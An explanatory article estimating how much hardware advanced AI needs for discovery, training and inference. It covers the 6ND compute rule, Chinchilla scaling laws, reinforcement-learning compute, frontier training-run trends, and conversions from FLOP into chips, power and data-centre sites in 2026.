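# Does advanced AI require large-scale hardware?

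## What scale means in AI, and the stages where it is needed

Scale in artificial intelligence means how much arithmetic went into making a system, how large the finished model is, and how many machines run it. The most capable systems have usually been among the largest, and their developers now build data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. This does not prove that capable AI has to be large, and two examples from 2026 seem to point in opposite directions. A model with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, runs on an iPhone, according to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone may download and run), barely fits into a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, advises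 using 64 chips or more, roughly a full rack, according to the cloud provider Hyperstack.

The two facts are compatible because the phone model is weaker than Kimi K3. Both facts concern only running a finished model, not how much computing went into making it.

To predict when future systems will arrive, forecasters need to know how much scale capable AI requires. Energy planners need to know it to decide how many power stations and lines to build. Lawmakers need to know because a rule that covers only large computers stops working once a capability can run on small ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, thinks frontier capabilities will probably be widely available less than a year after they appear.

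### What a model is, and where the computing goes

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very long calculations arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a parameter (also called a weight), adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a small further step such as turning negative sums into zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that in a network for images, the early layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes and the deeper ones to faces and objects. The network learns these features during training, without anyone specifying them by hand.

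Each use of a parameter therefore takes one multiplication and one addition. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and hardware speed in FLOP per second.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it takes about 2 FLOP per token for every parameter in use.

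Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, meaning that they take part in processing any one token. Each token therefore takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, some 27 times less than if every parameter were used. All 2.8 trillion must still be held in memory, because the next token may use different parts. Quantisation reduces the memory needed by storing each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter but under 4 GB at about one bit, which is how the phone model fits in a phone's memory.

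Training begins from random parameters. In pretraining, its longest-established stage, the computer runs the network over a huge body of text and compares the predictions with the tokens that really follow. The loss measures how bad those predictions are. For N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, no better than guessing among four equally likely options. (Perplexity is the name for that number of options, so loss is also log-perplexity.) At a probability of one half the loss is 0.69, and at certainty it is zero. After each batch of text an algorithm works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the parameter slightly that way. Loss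 falls fairly regularly as models, data and computing grow, and a scaling law is a formula, fitted to past runs, that predicts it from those three quantities.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but does not yet solve problems well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. A checker scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, so this stage of training consists largely of inference. Developers also use distillation, training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used across all these stages to produce the trained model.

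After a model is trained, a developer or user can let it write out long reasoning, have it try a problem repeatedly, or use many copies of it on the same problem. The computing this takes is called test-time compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the gains of 2025 came increasingly from test-time compute and other work after pretraining, and less from larger models alone. This makes it harder to judge a model's ability from its size.

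### Five questions in one

Whether advanced AI needs large-scale hardware is five separate questions. Four are about how much computing it takes to discover a method, train a model with it, run one copy of the model, and run many copies. The fifth is whether the machines have to be in the same place.

Discovery is the easiest of these stages to overlook. Researchers find out what works by trying it, and most trials never become a product. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development computing. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The final runs' share of FLOP, rather than spending, is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Even so, the cost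 of a model's final run is a poor guide to the cost of learning how to make it, and one can fall while the other rises. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computing than the earlier GPT-4.5, but had probably used more for the whole development effort, including experiments.

Training turns a known method into one particular set of parameters. It has an end, and its cost does not depend on how many people later use the result. Running one copy of the trained model mainly requires enough memory to hold the parameters. Speed then depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second a chip can read from its memory, because the chip must reread the active parameters for each step of output.

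The compute needed to run a model grows in proportion to the number of copies. Suppose a million copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters each produce 50 tokens per second. Together they need 10⁶ × 50 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. That would take ten thousand top-end chips running at their theoretical peak, and several times as many in practice. A company may therefore need a data centre to serve many customers, even if the hardware for one copy would fit in a cupboard.

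Whether chips need to be in one place depends largely on how much data they must exchange. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on the same parameters and must keep exchanging corrections to them, which favours a single site with very fast links. Running a model too big for one chip creates a similar need, since its chips pass intermediate results to one another for every token. Separate copies of a model working on separate tasks exchange almost nothing, so they can run in different places. Decentralised training is an attempt to train one model without a single site, using machines in many places joined by ordinary internet links.

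The phone model shows how much the answers can differ between stages. PrismML made it by compressing Qwen3.6 27B, a model already trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 2 for inference, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. Assuming a round figure of 15 trillion tokens of training text, the run needs 6 × 27 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹², or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A phone that performs 10¹³ FLOP per second would take about 7,700 years, even if it had enough memory, which it does not. A thousand data-centre chips running at a third of their rated speed would take just under three months.

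So this model needs a cluster to train but only a phone to run. A hundred million phones could each run a copy, with no data centre and no link between them. Thompson points out in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training one, so if only big models are capable, guarding their parameters becomes crucial.

### Four machines

Four kinds of machine cover most of the range. The figures are rounded to the nearest power of ten, and the speeds are for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers.

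| Machine | Memory | FLOP per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 10 GB | 10¹³ | 10 W |
| Gaming graphics card, in its PC | 10 GB | 10¹⁴ | 1,000 W |
| Eight-chip server | 1,000 GB | 10¹⁶ | 10,000 W |
| Large data centre | 100,000,000 GB | 10²¹ | 1,000,000,000 W |

Such coarse rounding hides a practical difference. A recent iPhone has 12 GB of memory, with about 6 GB available to a model, according to PrismML. A good gaming card has 24 GB, which is enough for models of about 30 billion parameters at four bits each, according to ModemGuides' *Best Open-Source LLMs of April 2026 + Hardware Needed* (2026). The server holds eight accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic, with 80 to 290 GB of memory each, depending on their age. Each accelerator performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second or more.

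The data-centre figure takes a few steps to estimate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego. Chips can be counted in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that some 15 million of them worldwide drew a little over 10 gigawatts at the start of the year. That is roughly 700 watts each, so a gigawatt powers about 1.5 million. Growth in the largest sites gives a similar estimate. Epoch AI counted 100,000 H100 equivalents at the largest site in September 2024 and found that the record doubles every seven months, which implies about 1.3 million by November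 2026. A million chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each give a total of 10²¹ FLOP per second.

The phone, the server and the data centre all perform about 10¹² FLOP per second per watt, so at this level of precision the data centre is no more efficient than the phone. It has about a hundred million times the phone's computing capacity, connected by fast internal links.

### What an estimate has to fix first

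"Does powerful AI need a data centre?" has no answer without a specified capability, reliability, breadth of tasks and date. A question that includes all four has an answer, even if nobody knows it exactly. An example is "What is the smallest machine that could, in December 2026, complete half of all software tasks that take an expert eight hours?"

The level of capability required directly affects the hardware needed. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports on a Mozilla survey of open models, with data to the start of September. On its chart of scores by hardware, the best open model that fits on one GPU scored 40 and the best that fits in one server scored 52.6, while the top score was about ten points higher than that. People might set the threshold for "advanced AI" at 40 or at 60, and the hardware required would differ accordingly.

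Reliability is easier to leave out, because a popular measure of ability requires success only half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. By Mozilla's fit to METR's data, the best closed models, which only their developers can run, manage tasks of 8 to 12 hours on this measure. Few employers would accept a 50% failure rate. Suppose a job has 20 steps, every step must succeed, and errors are independent. Finishing half of such jobs requires a success rate of 96.6% per step, while finishing 99% of them requires 99.95%. The error rate per step has to fall almost seventyfold, and an estimate of the computing needed for the lower standard doesn't show how much the higher one would need.

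Breadth matters because models are uneven, and hardware that is ample for one kind of work can fall well short on a similar kind. Scientific American's *When It Comes to AI Models, Bigger Isn’t Always Better* gives the example of a chatbot inside a refrigerator, which needs the vocabulary of food but no programming skill. Even the strongest models are uneven. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3 and the same size, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date). Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work through a computer's command line, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra led by 68.1 to 38.1.

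The date of an estimate matters because the hardware requirement keeps falling. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the computing needed for a given result. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* follows Apple's top laptops through three generations of chip. Their maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, but the models that fit into it improved. Prices have fallen too, though partly because of cheaper chips and competition. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that the price of output of about the quality of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Thompson puts the yearly gain at 2.8-fold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware. If those rates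 hold, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about fifteenfold in two years, so a 2024 estimate that was right at the time is now about fifteen times too high.

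## Estimating the computing a training run needs

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, one multiplication gives a good first estimate of the computing in its pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, credit the rule to a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

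The 6 comes from three pairs of operations. The first pair is the multiplication and addition that inference also needs. Working back through the network takes two more calculations of the same size. One finds how the error depends on each layer's inputs, which carries the error signal to the previous layer. The other finds how the error depends on each parameter and adds the result to a running total. Updating the parameters takes almost no computing by comparison, because it happens only once per batch, and a batch can hold millions of tokens.

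*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), gives all the numbers the rule needs. The model has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and it trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. So pretraining took about

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A common mistake is to use the total parameter count, which here gives 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 19 times too high. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that parameters a token does not use add nothing to the computing.

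The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes little computing in short texts, but the computing per token grows with the length of the text. Zhipu AI raised the text length from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens late in training, and cut the attention computing on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2 by comparing each token only with the most relevant earlier ones. Only about 5% of the training tokens came after the main corpus of 27 trillion, so leaving out attention changes this estimate little. The omission would matter more for a model that spent most of its training on very long documents.

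When a developer keeps N and D secret, an estimator can sometimes use the number of chips and the length of the run instead. According to leaked figures reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 95 days at full speed would be 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. At a third of full speed, the total is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

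### What ten times the computing buys

The 6ND rule gives the cost of a run. To predict the result, researchers fit a scaling law, and the best-known version has this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on unseen text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict text. For example, many words could follow "my name is". A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes B/D^β as the error from a limited amount of data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow. More computing can lower these two terms but not E.

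Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and computing grow. They advised developers to use most of any extra computing to train larger models. A developer with ten times the computing would use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. The big models of the period had many parameters relative to their training data. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

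Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then searched for the values of E, A, B, α and β that brought the formula's predictions closest to the measured losses. They reached a different answer, that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computing as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla did better, which was in effect a compute-equivalent gain from dividing the computing differently between parameters and data.

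*Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the 2020 study's error to its use of losses from early in training, which made large models with short training look better than they were. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and found other causes. The earlier study had left out the computing in the network's last layer, which is a large share of a small model's total, and had not tuned its small runs well.

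The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is uncertain. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for Gopher's training budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula gives a best size of 40 billion parameters, while another of their methods, used on a different collection of web text, gives 73 billion. Developers also no longer aim for 20. GLM-5 was trained on about 710 tokens for each active parameter, or 38 for each parameter in total. The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. A developer with many users saves money by training a smaller model for longer.

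The formula also shows what a larger budget is worth. Suppose a developer keeps computing fixed but moves 1% of it, so to speak, from data to size: N rises by 1% and D falls by 1%. The parameter term then shrinks by about α per cent and the data term grows by about β per cent. At the best division these changes cancel, so

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. Combined with C = 6ND, where C is the training compute, this gives the best size and amount of data for any budget:

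N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

Substituting these into the formula shows that both reducible terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the exponent is −0.154. Ten times the computing therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, a 30% reduction. To achieve this, the developer uses 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the computing.

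*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* provides a check by refitting the same formula to a different dataset. With α and β both at 0.353, ten times the computing cuts the reducible loss by 33%. This fit puts E at 1.87 and, for a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the reducible loss at only 0.16. Ten times the computing therefore lowers the total loss from about 2.03 to 1.97, a drop of less than 3%. Whether that gain is small depends on how much it improves the model's abilities, which the formula doesn't measure.

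Extrapolation is risky even for loss alone. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss from models that used up to 10,000 times less computing, but OpenAI had trained all of them by the same method, which is the easiest case. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the Chinchilla formula was fitted to small runs and used to predict runs up to 50 times larger. The predictions got worse as the gap widened. Mixture-of-experts models are a further difficulty because the formula has only one parameter count, N. For GLM-5, N could be the 40 billion active parameters or the 744 billion total, and the loss probably depends on both.

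### Adding reinforcement learning

An estimate for reinforcement learning starts with the number of tokens the model generates. Generating each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6, for a total of 8. If the developer trains on only a few of the model's attempts, the average per generated token falls towards 2. Some methods also run a second copy of the model over each attempt for comparison, which adds 2 more.

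GLM-5 went through three rounds of reinforcement learning, one each for reasoning, acting as an agent and general behaviour. Suppose a model of its size made ten million attempts in all, each 50,000 tokens long, and learned from every one. That is 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. At 8 × 40 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, this takes 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over 2% of the compute used for pretraining. Reinforcement learning would need about 21 trillion tokens, or some 430 million such attempts, to use as much compute as pretraining.

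Both cases are possible in 2026, so for a modern model 6ND gives only a lower bound on training compute. The true total could be twice as high if the developer relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of it waiting for data from memory.

### The largest runs, known and unknown

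Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. Over six years, the top of that range gives eleven times as much growth as the bottom.

Training compute is growing because developers use more chips, better chips and longer runs, but runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year. It calculated that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later gets better chips and methods and can overtake one who started early. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027. If training time then stops growing and nothing replaces its contribution, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold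 a year instead of fivefold.

The largest known training run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 70 times as much as GLM-5's pretraining. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI still listed it as the record in September 2026. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would now be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either growth has slowed or developers have passed Grok 4 without publishing the figures.

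There is some evidence of a slowdown. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had temporarily slowed scaling for safety reasons, and its largest planned training run was on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less, as ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the disclosure only covers "most" of the models.

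When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, outsiders can say little about its training compute. Epoch AI has sometimes estimated the compute of such models from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, because their scores also reflect the compute used to produce that reasoning. Nearly all the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, so the method is now of little use for estimating their training compute.

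When better evidence is unavailable, researchers infer a model's training compute from prices, executives' remarks and the company's stock of chips. In 2025 Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and labelled the figure speculative. The estimate looks high because, according to Anthropic's disclosure, most of its later models used less. Estimates for models whose training compute is undisclosed should have an error margin of at least a factor of five in either direction.

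### Why loss is a poor guide to particular abilities

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures are as ITHome reports them.

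| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores span 22 points. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length by reinforcement learning, so part of their lead comes from this training and part from the extra computing they use on each question. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points below o3, so ranking the four models by loss would not have put the strongest one first.

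Even without reinforcement learning, the average loss over all tokens can hide a large change in a few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the step that decides whether a mathematical argument works, and training raises the probability the model gives the right token there from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by (ln 50)/10,000, or about 0.0004, which is too little to notice on a chart, even though the model now gets the step right half the time instead of almost never.

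Forecasters therefore can't always predict new abilities from the loss curve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wrote that it had not been at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A forecaster can estimate the loss from a budget with moderate confidence, but can tell whether a model with that loss will be able to prove new theorems only by looking at earlier models that already could.

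### Sutton, Hooker and the small model that wins

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more computing win in the long run. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but search and learning on faster computers eventually worked better. Sutton expected the pattern to continue because computing keeps getting cheaper.

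Sara Hooker, former head of the research lab at the Canadian AI company Cohere, doubts that size matters this much. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger is always better, because laws that single out models by their training compute assume something similar. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Her best-known evidence is that small new models outperform large old ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that Hooker found the same trend across two years of entries to a public leaderboard.

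Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. By the 6ND rule, Meta used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and a research institute in Abu Dhabi used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Falcon's training took only about five times as much computing because Llama was trained on so many more tokens. The 2023 fit of the scaling law predicts a loss of about 2.07 for Llama and 1.98 for Falcon, so with equally good data and methods, Falcon should have won. Llama probably won because it had better data and better training after pretraining, both of which the formula holds constant.

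Hooker is right that the size of an old model overstates what a new one needs for the same ability, which matters when estimating hardware. This is weaker evidence that returns to size are falling, because the models in each pair differ in date as well as size. The fair comparison is between models of different sizes from the same developer at the same time, and the larger one usually performs better. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 50 times the computing of Llama-3 8B, was much stronger. The scaling law has always included diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase removes 30% of the remainder and each reduction is therefore smaller than the last.

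Some small models also perform well because large models helped train them. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the report is right, a 6ND estimate for Sonnet alone leaves out most of the computing used to make it.

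GPT-4.5 is harder to reconcile with Sutton's thesis. OpenAI scaled up pretraining to make the model, released in early 2025, and many found it disappointing. According to Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Its successor, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute, partly because chips were scarce and partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing into performance, mainly reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning combines search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommended, so the episode is stronger evidence against larger pretraining runs than against his thesis.

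Better methods are also hard to separate from more computing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the computing needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a method widens the largest developers' advantage while reducing the computing needed for any given result.

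According to Anthropic's disclosure, some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the state of the art used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is under a fifth of the computing used to train Grok 4 a year or so earlier. This is stronger evidence for Hooker's view than the comparison of Llama with Falcon, because it concerns the most capable models in the world. If Mythos and Fable turn out to have used far more, the strongest models will still have come from some of the largest training runs, as Sutton would expect.

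## Converting computing into chips, electricity and buildings

A training run's FLOP total becomes a number of chips once an estimator knows how fast each chip is, how much of that speed the run uses and how long it lasts:

chips = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful training. Developers seldom publish the figure, so 40% is an assumption, slightly higher than the one-third that fits the leaked numbers for GPT-4.

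Take a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, that has to finish in 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The run needs

10²⁷ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 325,000 chips.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the power for the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that to 1.4 kilowatts. The whole run therefore draws about 450 megawatts, more than half of San Diego's average electricity demand.

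Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over most spending on AI chips in 2025, and its successor, Rubin, has only recently started shipping. In a stock-market filing quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, says the first cluster at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, which uses Blackwell chips, has about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts of power. Epoch AI takes this to be the power of the servers alone. Adding 14% for networking and other equipment gives 239 megawatts of IT power, or 2.2 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other building loads add another 20% to 40%, by the defaults in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so each chip needs at least 2.6 kilowatts. A Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the same run needs 129,000 chips and roughly 330 megawatts.

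The saving in power looks small partly because 2.6 kilowatts is a peak figure, while the H100's 1.4 kilowatts is closer to an average. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. With the same allowances for networking and cooling, each H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts at peak, and the run using H100s needs a site of about 570 megawatts.

### Utilisation, precision and run length

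Both estimates assumed 16-bit arithmetic. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. Each H100 row after the first changes one input of the original estimate.

| Run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Chips | Power with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 325,000 | 450 MW |
| H100 at 30% utilisation | 433,000 | 610 MW |
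| H100 at 50% utilisation | 260,000 | 360 MW |
| H100 with 8-bit numbers | 162,000 | 230 MW |
| H100 over 180 days | 162,000 | 230 MW |
| Blackwell, 16-bit, 40%, 90 days | 129,000 | 330 MW |
| Blackwell with 8-bit numbers | 64,000 | 170 MW |

The effects of chip type, numerical precision, utilisation and running time multiply. Performing 10²⁷ FLOP would take 433,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation for 90 days, but 26,000 Blackwell chips could do it using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation for 180 days. Two correct estimates of the hardware needed can therefore differ almost seventeenfold.

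In practice, the gain from 8-bit numbers is somewhat less than twofold, because developers keep some sensitive steps at higher precision. They also cannot repeat this gain many times, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little or no room to shrink further, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

Epoch AI's cost model estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and the rest for land, buildings and utilities. The 64,000 Blackwell chips in the last row use about 140 megawatts before cooling, so they and their buildings cost about $5.3 billion. The developer can reuse them after the run, and leading chips have typically remained in use for frontier training until about four years after their release. If the developer spreads the cost over four years, the 90-day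 run's share is about $330 million. Electricity adds only about $22 million at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, but a developer still needs enough of it to run the chips.

A developer could use fewer chips by training for longer, but not usefully beyond about nine months, the limit that Epoch AI calculated. To see where that limit comes from, suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date and its training run keeps the chips and methods that were available at the start. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g, a run of length t achieves an amount proportional to

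t × e^(−gt),

which is greatest at t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. Then g is ln 4.05, about 1.4 per year, and the best length is 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's own median, which has a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. By the same formula, extending a run from three months to six achieves 41% more instead of twice as much, and a one-year run achieves slightly less than a six-month one. Developers can soften the trade-off by adding new chips partway through, which Epoch AI thinks is possible with some engineering effort.

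### The largest sites in late 2026

Operators rarely publish chip counts, so Epoch AI estimates them for most sites using satellite images of the cooling equipment. Its researchers count the fans to work out how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. They divide this by the power per chip to get the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

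During November 2026 its estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, which moved the site past New Carlisle. Epoch AI's five largest sites by IT power are now these:

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100 equivalents | Watts per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,270 |
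| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 810 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 880 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 830 |

The H100 equivalents compare chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. Colossus 2 held about 440,000 actual chips in June, all Blackwell. If SpaceXAI has since added more of the same kind, Colossus 2 now has about 580,000.

A site's power alone is a poor guide to its computing capacity. New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips, has more power than Abilene but less computing. Computing per watt is even lower in China, where US export controls restrict which chips companies can buy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts but only 81,000 H100 equivalents, or 2,100 watts for each.

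If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for one run, at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, 18 times the training compute of Grok 4. The 10²⁷ FLOP run would take ten days. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a model on that scale. Three companies use the site, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor, and they have other work for the chips.

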